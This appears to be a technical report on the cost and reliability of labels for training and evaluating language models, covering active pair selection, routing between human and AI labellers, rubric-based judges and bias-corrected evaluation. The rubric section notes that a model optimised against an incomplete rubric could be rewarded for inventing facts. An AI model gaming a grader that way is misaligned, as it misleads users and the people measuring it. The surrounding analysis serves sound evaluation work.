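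Each method's pairs then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each score rose above the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the pairs were chosen | Average gain on four tests after DPO | Gain on a test of reward models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
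| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

After DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the gap rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Much of the advantage came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, but the gap rules stayed ahead without it. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random choice. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

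The rule based on uncertainty alone did worse than random choice in DPO. It kept picking answers from small, older models because their quality was erratic and hard to predict. Even the preferred answers in its pairs averaged 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs and 4.8 for DRTS, so the model learned from worse examples.

The method in the last row of the table uses no labeller and assumes that the larger Qwen model's answer is always better, yet it gave the best average result after DPO. Much of the benefit of large gaps therefore seems to come from the choice of training text rather than the labels. A developer could have an AI label most large-gap pairs and save human labellers for pairs where it is unclear which answer is better. This advice does not extend to training reward models, where the Qwen method failed badly.

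### Why the results differ

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues got their null result by comparing an active rule with random choice, both trained online. Much of the tenfold saving may therefore come from online training. Both findings could be right if online training helps a great deal and selection adds a smaller amount that depends on the rule.

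The rules also measured different things. The Google DeepMind rule measures disagreement between reward models, which is uncertainty that a label could reduce. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested starts from how unpredictable the model's text is. A request for a poem has many good answers, so the text stays unpredictable however many labels the team buys. The rule also tends to favour prompts with long replies, because it adds up unpredictability over the whole answer. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against using disagreement between reward models.

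It also matters how much the answers vary in quality. When a single model writes them all, most are about equally good, so there may be few pairs with a large gap in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Results were much worse with only the 15 largest models, but the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as all 30.

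Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models need so little steering that almost any sample of their answers is informative enough. The other experiments give this explanation little support. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was larger than any that Oh and colleagues trained, and it gained a lot from active selection. The saving that Melo and colleagues found hardly changed between 7 and 140 billion parameters, though they measured only how well reward models predict choices. None of these studies compared active and random selection while training a very large chatbot.

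Of these language-model experiments, only BAL-PM's used labels from people, and it reported the 33% saving on familiar text. That makes 33% the most relevant figure for a team buying human labels to train a reward model, and a more sensible starting assumption than a tenfold saving. The best selection rule depends on how the team will use the labels. Choosing items for disagreement and variety suits a reward model, while choosing items with large gaps suits DPO.

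### When selection pays for itself

Suppose a team would need N random labels at a price of c each, and selection would give the same result with a share s fewer. Selection costs k in computing for each label it chooses, plus a fixed amount F for building and testing the system. It breaks even when the saving on labels, s × N × c, equals F + (1 − s) × N × k, which gives:

s = (k + F/N) / (c + k)

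The slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds 172 seconds per cycle. At $4 an hour for the processor, that costs about $0.19. A cycle normally produces a whole batch of labels, but even if it produced only one, k would be just $0.19. If the fixed cost is $30,000, the break-even points are:

| Kind of label | Price | Random labels needed | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | $0.01 | 1,000,000 | Impossible |
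| Human comparison | $5 | 30,000 | 23% |
| Specialist's grade | $200 | 1,000 | 15% |

Selecting items for AI labeling would cost more than it could save, because all the AI labels together cost only $10,000. With human labels, it hardly matters that selection takes 20 times as long to run, and most of the cost of selection is the engineers' time. A 33% saving on the $5 comparisons would make selection worthwhile, though not by a wide margin.

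The margin disappears if the selected pairs take longer to judge, as close calls often do. If each one costs 30% more to label, the break-even saving for the $5 comparisons rises from 23% to 40%. A team should therefore record how long people spend on selected and random pairs, as well as the number of labels.

Delay is another drawback. A method that updates after every 64 labels needs about 300 rounds to collect 20,000, which takes ten months if a contractor returns one round a day. Larger batches are faster, but they make near-duplicates more of a problem.

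However, a team can keep its spending roughly the same and take most of the benefit as a better model. On the √(ln M) curve from the earlier example, with b at $1 million and labels at $5, that gain is worth about $62,000, while buying a third fewer labels saves about $52,000.

A small trial can show whether the saving is real. The team splits its prompts at random into two halves, then chooses pairs by the selection rule in one half and at random in the other. It trains a model on each half in the same way and tests both models on a separate random set of labelled pairs. Without the randomly chosen pairs for comparison, the team could easily credit the rule with an improvement that came from better training.

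### Signs that selection is going wrong

Noisy items can crowd out useful ones, especially under plain uncertainty sampling. The team can check for this by having a second person judge 200 of the selected pairs and 200 random ones. If people agree on 73% of the random pairs but only 55% of the selected ones, many of the selected labels may be little better than chance. Some drop in agreement is normal, because close calls can be informative, but it is a warning sign if the reward model is also improving no faster than it would with random pairs. A bonus for variety can make this problem worse. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM could give high scores to nonsensical prompts if they look unlike everything else in the pool.

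A team can check a batch for near-duplicates by measuring the share of distinct prompts, which was about 70% for selection by plain disagreement in the Reddit experiment. This measure catches only exact copies, so it misses rewordings such as the second medical question. A better test is to label half of the batch, update the reward model and score the other half again. If the scores drop sharply, labeling the other half would mean paying for the same information twice.

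Confident errors are harder to spot. In the example pool, all four models give the fluent falsehood a 95% chance of beating the clumsy truth, because none of them has a feature for truth. Uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and D-optimal design would leave this pair unlabelled. A gap rule would pick it soon after the garbled answer, and a person who checked the facts could correct the mistake. If the team skips the human label because the outcome seems obvious, the falsehood goes into the training data as the better answer.

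The team can look for such errors by spending perhaps a tenth of its budget on random pairs. When the ensemble is 95% confident in its prediction, people should disagree with it about 5% of the time. If they disagree 20% of the time, the ensemble is overconfident, and the selection rule is relying on bad estimates. If 2% of all pairs contain a confident error, a random sample of 150 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

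Finally, reusing the selected labels as a test set gives a biased estimate of accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, and users produce equal numbers of each. Its true accuracy is 80%, but it would score 68% on a selected set that is nine-tenths hard pairs. As the model improves, the selection rule picks harder pairs, so the score may stay flat or fall. A set chosen for large gaps has the opposite bias and makes almost any reward model look excellent. A clear difference between accuracy on the selected pairs and on the random ones is a sign of either problem.

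Reweighting can correct the bias only if every pair had a known chance of selection above zero, and a rule that always takes the highest scores gives most pairs no chance. Zhao and Jun point out that selection can also make error ranges wrong, because the standard formulas assume that earlier answers did not influence which pairs people judged later. To keep its guarantee valid, one of their algorithms uses the first set of labels only to decide which pairs matter, then trains the final reward model on newly bought labels for all those pairs. The new labels are expensive and use up part of what selection saved.

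## Dividing the work between people and AI labellers

Active selection leaves most of the pool unlabelled. Because an AI label costs less than a cent, a developer can instead have an AI label everything and pay people to label only the items where they would improve on its answers. How much people improve on the AI's answers depends on the kinds of mistakes people and the AI make.

### Why more AI labels don't remove their bias

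By Lambert's rule of thumb, noise is the main problem with human labels and bias with AI labels. When a developer averages n independent labels, the expected squared error is:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance / n

Buying more labels reduces only the second term. Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer the longer of two answers, and the true figure is 50%. People's choices vary but are right on average, while an AI labeller picks the longer answer 60% of the time. With human labels at $5 and AI labels at $0.01, the typical errors are:

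| Number of labels | Human error | Human cost | AI error | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | $500 | 11.1 points | $1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | $50,000 | 10.0 points | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | $5 million | 10.0 points | $10,000 |

In this example, an unlimited supply of AI labels with a bias of b percentage points is only as accurate as (50/b)² human labels. That is 25 human labels, costing $125, if the bias is 10 points, and 2,500 labels, costing $12,500, if it is one point. A developer can't tell how large the bias is from the AI labels alone.

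Bias can also reverse the ranking a reward model learns. Suppose 80% of users prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one. If people randomly record the wrong choice 10% of the time, 74% of their labels still favour the correct answer, and the reward model ranks it higher. But if an AI labeller's bias towards long answers leaves only 40% of its labels favouring the correct one, the reward model learns the wrong ranking, and more labels from it will make that ranking more certain.

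Developers can remove some biases once they know about them. Showing each pair of answers in both orders cancels a preference for the first one. Lambert also notes that language models tend to prefer their own answers, which developers can avoid by using a different model as the labeller. Having several models vote helps only where their biases differ. People have biases too, such as favouring answers that open strongly, so the rule of thumb is only a starting point.

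### Early tests of AI feedback

In Constitutional AI, from 2022, Anthropic used written principles both to revise answers and to produce AI labels. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit the principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewritten answers before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, and that Anthropic did not compare the two directly.

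They made that comparison themselves, in work that first appeared in 2023. They trained one set of models on existing human preference comparisons and another on the same pairs with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. People then judged the results:

| Task and measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
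| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two kinds of model directly. On harmlessness, where the starting model scored 64%, AI labels did clearly better than human labels. When the AI labeller was the same size as the model it was helping to train, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

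Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work better. Lambert observes that the early successes of AI feedback came largely from tests of chat. He reports that on broader tests that included reasoning, later research got the best results by sending difficult items to people and most of the rest to an AI.

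### What a router is worth

A router is a rule or model that decides who labels each item. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. AI labels cost $0.01 each and 15% are wrong, while human labels cost $5 each and 10% are wrong. The developer has the AI label everything for $100, then replaces 2,000 of its labels with human ones for $10,000.

The AI mislabels 1,500 of the 10,000 items. If the 2,000 items that people label include 80% of those errors, 300 AI errors remain and people make 200 of their own, so 5% of all labels are wrong. If the developer chooses the 2,000 items at random, they include only 300 of the AI's errors. The remaining 1,200 AI errors and the 200 human errors then make 14% of all labels wrong.

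| Who labels what | Share wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 15% | $100 |
| People replace 2,000 random labels | 14% | $10,100 |
| People replace 2,000 labels with half the AI's errors | 9.5% | $10,100 |
| People replace 2,000 labels with 80% of the AI's errors | 5% | $10,100 |
| People label everything | 10% | $50,000 |

With a good router, people and AI together produce better labels than either would alone, because each gets right some items that the other gets wrong. The value of the human labels depends almost entirely on the router's hit rate, which is the share of the items sent to people that the AI had labelled wrongly. Removing an error costs $10 at a hit rate of 80%, but $100 when items are chosen at random, because new human errors then offset two-thirds of the corrections.

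People may also make more mistakes on the items that confuse the AI. Suppose they mislabel 30% of the 2,000 hard items and 5% of the other 8,000, which still averages 10%. Sending the hard items to people then leaves 9% of all 10,000 labels wrong instead of 5%. The developer could get a second opinion on each hard item, and a third where the first two disagree. If the mistakes are independent, this lowers the overall error rate to about 7.3%, but raises the cost of the human labels to $24,200.

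A developer should therefore measure human accuracy on routed items rather than typical ones. It can measure the router's hit rate by having people check a random sample of the AI labels that the router did not send to people. With the 80% router, 3.75% of those labels are wrong, and reviewers who err 10% of the time would disagree with about 13% of them. With a useless router, they would disagree with 22%. A sample of 400 labels is enough to distinguish the two cases.

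### Correcting the AI's likely mistakes

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, uses an ordinary reward model as a router. GPT-4o first labels every pair. A reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs, and the program ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support each label. If the scores contradict a label even after the model has trained on it, that label probably conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data.

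The program automatically reverses the most strongly disputed labels, and people label the next most suspect group. The next reward model trains on those human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels most consistent with the previous model. Training leaves out many of the doubtful labels in between. After several rounds on a random quarter of the data, the latest reward model relabels the full dataset.

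Reversing the AI's labels makes sense whenever more than half of them are wrong. In the routing example, 60% of the AI's labels on the 2,000 suspect items are wrong. Reversing them all would reduce the error rate across the 10,000 labels from 15% to 11% at no extra cost. The $10,000 spent on human labels therefore accounts only for the further reduction from 11% to 5%.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic and 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Using human labels for 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second, they raised the accuracy of the reward model from 74.7% to 89.6% on replies and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries. They then trained language models with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with the starting model's:

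| Labels used for training | Win rate on chatbot replies | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on suspect items (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $5 per label, labelling 6% of the first dataset would cost about $48,000, and labelling all of it would cost about $805,000. RLTHF also beat training on human labels alone, but its lead was about two points, which is near the limit of what sampling error could produce with 4,000 test prompts.

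However, the experiment used no new human labels. The "human" labels came from the original datasets, and Xu and colleagues corrected them first. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed those that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for the replies and 20% for the summaries. They did this because mistaken human labels were hard to separate from the difficult items that RLTHF sends to people. The correction improved the DPO results, but it also removed much of the human error that a real project would face on those items. It also made the labels easier for another reward model to learn. The 6% and 7% figures are therefore probably too low for a team working with real annotators.

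The comparison with random choice also tests how the labels are used, not just which items people label. In a separate run that started from a weaker AI labeller, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy on chatbot replies from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without either repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful AI ones, accuracy reached only 75.8%, even though people still labelled suspect items. That is almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. A few thousand corrections have little effect if the training data still contains tens of thousands of contradictory AI labels.

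### Setting the threshold for human review

A router also needs a rule for how many items to send. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each item's uncertainty score with two thresholds. A fast model labels items below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest.

To set the thresholds, the developer gets correct labels for a random sample of items and works out how many errors each pair of thresholds would have allowed. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate:

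Upper limit = observed error rate + z × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the sample size and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the developer will accept an error rate of up to 5% and has 1,000 sampled labels. If a pair of thresholds gives a 3.5% error rate in the sample, the upper limit is about 4.5%, so the pair passes. If the sample error rate is 4.5%, the upper limit is about 5.6%, and the developer must send more items to people. The developer then picks the cheapest pair that passes.

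On a set of mathematics problems, this method cost 78.5% less than having people label everything and kept errors below 5%. But the experiments used the benchmarks' answer keys in place of human labels, and the guarantee assumes every human label is correct. If people are wrong 10% of the time and the router picks items at random, the developer in the routing example can't get the error rate below 10%, however many labels it buys. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar three-way system for labelling e-commerce data. It also treats human review as correct, though it acknowledges that reviewers can disagree, especially about subjective rules.

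The guarantee also holds only if future items resemble the sample. If a chatbot's users start asking more medical questions, the developer needs a new sample to reset the thresholds.

A rougher method starts from the AI's error rate. An AI that makes 1,500 mistakes needs 1,500 human labels if the router finds mistakes perfectly, and more if it doesn't. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends adding a buffer for the mistakes the router misses. In its experiments, a 10% buffer recovered nearly all the accuracy that the trained models had lost to missed mistakes on four of six datasets, and some of it on the other two.

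### When the AI is confidently wrong

Routers that rely on the AI's uncertainty can't find mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Suppose 600 of the 1,500 errors in the routing example are of this kind. Even if the 2,000 most uncertain items contain all the other 900, 8% of the labels will still be wrong after people relabel those items. Sending people another 2,000 items raises this to 10%, because they would mislabel some items the AI had got right.

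*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an extreme case, in which a model is its own labeller. The model solved each mathematics problem several times, and training treated its most common answer as correct. Accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed. Where the most common answer was wrong, training reinforced it, so the model became more confident in its mistakes and the labels got worse. When the researchers left out the problems with wrong labels, training remained stable.

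They then gave the model the correct answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which ones. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| How they chose the problems | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No correct answers supplied | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| At random | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| By how varied the model's answers were | 31.5% | 36.9% |
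| With a learned router | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers for every problem | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing by uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, and neither was much better than supplying no answers.

A small calculation shows why. The training method scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, so a wrong label changes every score in the group. Wang and colleagues measure the damage as the distance between the scores under the correct label and the scores under the assumed one. For 16 answers to one problem, the distance can be at most 8:

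| The 16 answers | Uncertainty | Damage from the assumed label |
|---|---|---|
| 15 give the same wrong answer, 1 is right | 0.3 bits | 8.0 |
| 6 give the same wrong answer, 5 are right, 5 are all different | 2.3 bits | 7.0 |
| 6 are right, 10 are all different | 3.0 bits | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would pick the third problem first, although its label is already correct. It would leave the first problem until last, although training on that problem rewards 15 wrong answers and heavily penalises the only right one.

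The learned router uses two small classifiers trained on the correct answers supplied so far. Their inputs are the model's internal activity and the length and variety of its answers. The first classifier estimates whether the most common answer is right, and the router keeps the labels that look most reliable for training. The second estimates how much damage each remaining label would do, and the router requests correct answers for the most damaging ones and discards the other doubtful problems. Discarding them matters, because the simpler selection methods also worked better when training used only the problems with known answers.

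The answers came from an existing dataset rather than from people, and mathematics problems have right answers. A separate AI labeller that stays fixed during training also wouldn't become more confident in its mistakes, as this model did. But it can still be confident in some wrong labels, and uncertainty sampling will miss those because it selects the cases where the labeller is unsure.

RLTHF has a related weakness. If the AI consistently favours confident-sounding answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to favour them too, and its agreement will make those labels look reliable. Before relying on the AI's labels, Xu and colleagues have people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs (at most 161 for the chatbot replies), drawn from those that look easiest. That is enough to reveal that the AI has badly misunderstood the task, but a bias affecting 2% of pairs would cause only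 about three errors, too few to notice among ordinary disagreements.

### People guiding AI labellers

Human labels can also show an AI how to label similar items. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Skywork-Reward-V2* to clean up 40 million preference comparisons from public datasets, most of which contained text written by language models.

The process ran in eight rounds. People carefully checked a small set of pairs, and a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs was then tested on predicting the human verdicts. Wherever it failed, the program found similar unchecked pairs and sent them to a group of language models to label. Each request included up to eight similar pairs that people had already judged. In a second stage without human labelling, reward models and language models filtered tens of millions more pairs, leaving 26 million in the final training set.

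The resulting reward model had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier model.

Liu and colleagues tested different ways of filtering the data in the first round to find out what the people contributed. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved the result by 0.9 points compared with filtering without the examples.

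The labels did come from people, but people with a lot of help. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, could use search engines and leading language models, though they had to make the final judgement themselves. A separate test shows how much this help mattered:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
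| Also AI-written notes on what makes a good answer | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 3.2 |

Each version used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from people working without help could be due to chance. A developer that pays for human labels but bans AI tools to keep the labels purely human may lose most of their value on questions of fact.

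These results are weaker evidence about taste and values. About three-quarters of the pairs had a fairly objective answer, and the annotators prioritized those pairs. They discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

The human labelling was cheap, at most about $84,000 in total. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. The final dataset has about 260 pairs for every human label.

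For a team with $50,000, Liu and colleagues suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each. But the guided labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000. The budget would cover 40,000 human labels ($20,000), 200,000 guided AI labels ($10,000) and 2 million automatic checks ($20,000).

This success doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that adding AI labels to human ones brought no benefit, because the two projects used human labels differently. Lee and colleagues trained on both kinds of label together, while Liu and colleagues used human labels to find the AI's weak spots and show it how to judge similar cases.

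### Reusing an expert's judgement with a rubric

A rubric contains more information than labelled examples because it records the reasons behind an expert's judgements. It is usually specific to one prompt or field, unlike the general principles used in Constitutional AI, and it can give each criterion a weight. One template that Lambert reproduces gives essential, important and optional criteria a weight from 1 to 5, and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2.

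Suppose a specialist spends four hours writing and testing a rubric at $225 an hour, including the platform's margin, for a total of $900. If an LLM judge then uses the rubric to grade 5,000 answers at $0.01 each, the total rises to $950, or $0.19 per answer. Having specialists grade all 5,000 at the earlier price of $200 each would cost $1 million. The rubric saves money if there are at least five answers to grade.

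The saving comes with a risk, because anything the expert forgets to write down is missing from every grade. For example, the prompt for the museum rubric described earlier asked for five obscure artefacts, but no criterion requires them to be obscure, so the Rosetta Stone would be acceptable. None of the five hard rules requires the artefacts to exist, either. Accuracy appears only in one of the looser principles, together with clarity and organisation.

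Suppose each hard rule is worth two points and each principle is worth one. An answer that invents five artefacts with mysterious histories loses at most one point out of 15, while a truthful answer that fails to intrigue the reader loses two. Training on these scores would reward the invented answer. An expert who read both answers would probably notice the problem immediately, even if they hadn't anticipated it.

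If a rubric omits a quality that tends to fall as the rubric score rises, optimising harder for the score makes that quality worse. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is −0.3, the best of 100 answers by rubric score will be about 0.75 standard deviations below average on the missing quality, and the best of 10,000 about 1.2 below. If the missing quality is unrelated to the score, picking the highest-scoring answer leaves it unchanged on average.

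When a language model drafts the rubric, omissions can be harder to find, because a similar model may miss the same things when it applies the rubric. The template that Lambert reproduces reduces this risk by giving the drafting model an ideal answer, which an expert could write. The template includes a warning that even this answer may not cover everything.

The best place to look for omissions in the rubric is among the highest-scoring answers. The developer can ask an expert to read 20 of them without the rubric and describe anything wrong. If 15% of the top answers share a fault that the rubric misses, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 will have it. The review adds $4,000 at $200 per answer, which brings the total cost to about $1 for each of the 5,000 answers. The expert can then add the missing criterion, and the LLM judge can regrade all 5,000 for another $50.

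## Buying labels to measure a model

An LLM judge with a good rubric can grade thousands of answers for a few dollars, but its average grade may still be several points too high or too low. A developer who wants to know how good a model is therefore needs some human labels, usually on different items from those that help most in training. The developer uses these labels to estimate the quality of all the outputs nobody checked, so it has to pick outputs for labeling at random, or at least with known probabilities.

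### Sizing the sample to the decision

Suppose a team will ship a new chatbot if people prefer its answers to the current one's more than half the time. With n comparisons, the standard error is about 50/√n percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 780 comparisons, which cost $3,900 at $5 each. Detecting a preference of 51% takes about 19,600 comparisons and costs $98,000. If the team would ship anyway when the two models are that close, the extra labels have no expected value (EVSI), even though they make the estimate more precise.

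The team also has to keep test labels out of training and every other choice it makes while developing the model. Suppose it tests ten equally good models on 400 comparisons each and picks the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the winner's score will overstate its quality by nearly four points on average. Testing only the winner again on a fresh sample removes this bias.

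### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

The standard way to combine a judge with people is prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large random sample, people label a small one that the judge also scores, and the team uses the small sample to measure the judge's bias:

Estimate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human − judge) on the small sample

Say a judge passes 86% of 10,000 replies. On another 400 replies, people pass 78% and the judge passes 85%. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 86 − 7 = 79%. The correction is right on average however biased the judge is, provided both samples come from the same pool of replies.

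It also reduces random error if the human–judge gap varies less than the human verdicts do. In this example, suppose the judge passes but people fail 9% of all replies, and the judge fails but people pass another 2%. The standard error is then 1.66 points, compared with 2.07 for the 400 human labels alone.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a weighted version that avoids this:

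Estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small one)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best value depends on how closely those scores follow the human ones. Here it is 0.73, which gives an estimate of 78.7% with a standard error of 1.59 points. The 400 human labels are then as informative as about 680 would be without the judge.

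With unlimited judge scores, the gain depends only on the correlation ρ between human and judge. The judge's scores account for a share ρ² of the variance in human verdicts, so only the remaining 1 − ρ² still has to average out over the human sample. Each human label therefore goes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as far. For a target that would take 2,500 human labels without a judge, the savings are:

| Correlation with people | How far each label goes | Human labels needed | Cost at $5 |
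|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 2,275 | $11,375 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1,875 | $9,375 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 1,275 | $6,375 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 475 | $2,375 |

Agreement and correlation are different measures. The judge in the example agrees with people on 89% of replies, but its correlation with them is only 0.66. When most replies pass, a judge can agree with people most of the time just by passing nearly everything.

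### Dividing the money between people and judges

Judge scores are cheap but not free. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a rule for splitting a budget between n judge scores at a price of c_S and m trusted labels at a price of c_Y. They treat the total variance as the sum of two parts, σ²_eval/n from having scored only some outputs and σ²_cal/m from having corrected the judge with only some labels. At the best split, another dollar reduces the variance by the same amount whichever it buys, which gives:

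m / n = √(c_S / c_Y) × √(σ²_cal / σ²_eval)

In their benchmark, σ²_cal was about 0.45 times σ²_eval. If that ratio held for human labels at $5 and judge scores at $0.01, the team should buy 3 human labels for every 100 judge scores. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 62,500 judge scores ($625) and 1,875 human labels ($9,375). Spending it all on human labels would buy 2,000, only 125 more.

A team can check its split without the formula. At the optimum, the share of the variance that comes from the correction equals the share of the money spent on trusted labels. If the correction causes 90% of the variance but trusted labels take up 50% of the spending, the team should buy more trusted labels.

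Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on about 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, answered by five systems, one of which was told to be unhelpful. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged the answers. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people, and cost about 16 times as much as the judge's. The method learns to predict GPT-5's score from the judge's score and the answer's length, then corrects for the average error that remains. With trusted labels on 5% of the prompts, it ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly. The average over all the sample sizes and label shares they tried was 94%.

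The total cost was $4.05, about a fourteenth of the $55 it would have cost to label every answer with GPT-5. But labelling every answer gives far more precision than ranking five systems requires, so the saving does not mean that each trusted label was 14 times as useful. The uncorrected judge also ranked 91% of pairs correctly on average. The correction mattered much more for the scores. None of the uncorrected 95% error ranges contained the true value, while about 95% of the corrected ones did.

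Two models given identical grading instructions may also agree more than a model and a person would, so a team using human labels should estimate the variances from its own pilot. By their own rule, Landesberg and Narayan bought too few trusted labels to get the greatest precision. With 1,000 prompts, the best share was about 17%, and they used 5%.

A correction to the judge that works for one model may not work for another. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking it with 50 to 200 trusted labels per model, by testing whether the average remaining error is zero. The correction they learned on one system worked for three others, but for an unhelpful one the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065. A check of this size catches only large errors. If the remaining errors have a standard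 deviation of 0.2, 100 labels will usually reveal a bias of 0.06 but not one of 0.02, and two good models could differ by only 0.02.

For teams with several judges to choose from, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding how many outputs to send to each judge, to each combination of judges and to people. The method relies mainly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds better, more expensive ones as the budget grows. It needs a small initial sample, or older labelled data, to estimate how the scores are related.

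Judges also give different scores when asked the same question twice. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, repeat the question more often for answers whose scores vary most. This reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternative with about half as many queries. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, also choose among judges, and find that the best judge for each answer is the one whose price times variance is lowest. A judge that costs $0.02 with a variance of 0.3 is therefore a better buy than one that costs $0.002 with a variance of 4.

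Both of these methods assume that a judge's scores are right on average, so they don't correct bias. They also save little when most of the budget goes to paying people. In the $10,000 example, halving what the judge costs would save about 3% of the budget.

### Why judges save less on the best models

A judge helps least with a developer's newest model, which is the one the developer most needs to measure. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

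Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge rates 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge's ten mistakes do the least harm if it catches all ten bad answers and wrongly flags ten good ones. Half of its 20 flags are then false alarms, and only people can tell which. The correlation between the judge's ratings and the human labels is 0.67, which makes each human label as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge instead misses five bad answers and wrongly flags five good ones, each label is only as useful as 1.25. If the judge stays as accurate as the model, the best-case multiplier approaches 2 as bad answers become rarer, but never exceeds it.

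In the best case here, the simple correction with λ = 1 wouldn't help, because the gap between human and judge varies as much as the human verdicts do. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* when they account for cost. With the simple correction, a team should ignore the judge if its average squared error is larger than the variance of the human labels, or only very slightly smaller. For pass/fail grades, the average squared error is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. If people pass 95% of a model's answers, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time has an error of 5%, which is too high for it to be worth using this way.

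The factor-of-two limit assumes that grades are pass or fail, that the labelled items are a simple random sample, and that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, at least for prediction-powered inference. They also show that a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is below 1, can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 2/ε.

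The fivefold saving at a correlation of 0.9 is consistent with this, but it requires a judge that makes at most about 38% as many mistakes as the model. In practice, the judge usually has to be even more accurate. If its mistakes are evenly split between wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers, a correlation of 0.9 requires 97% agreement with people when the model fails 20% of the time, and 99% when it fails 5% of the time.

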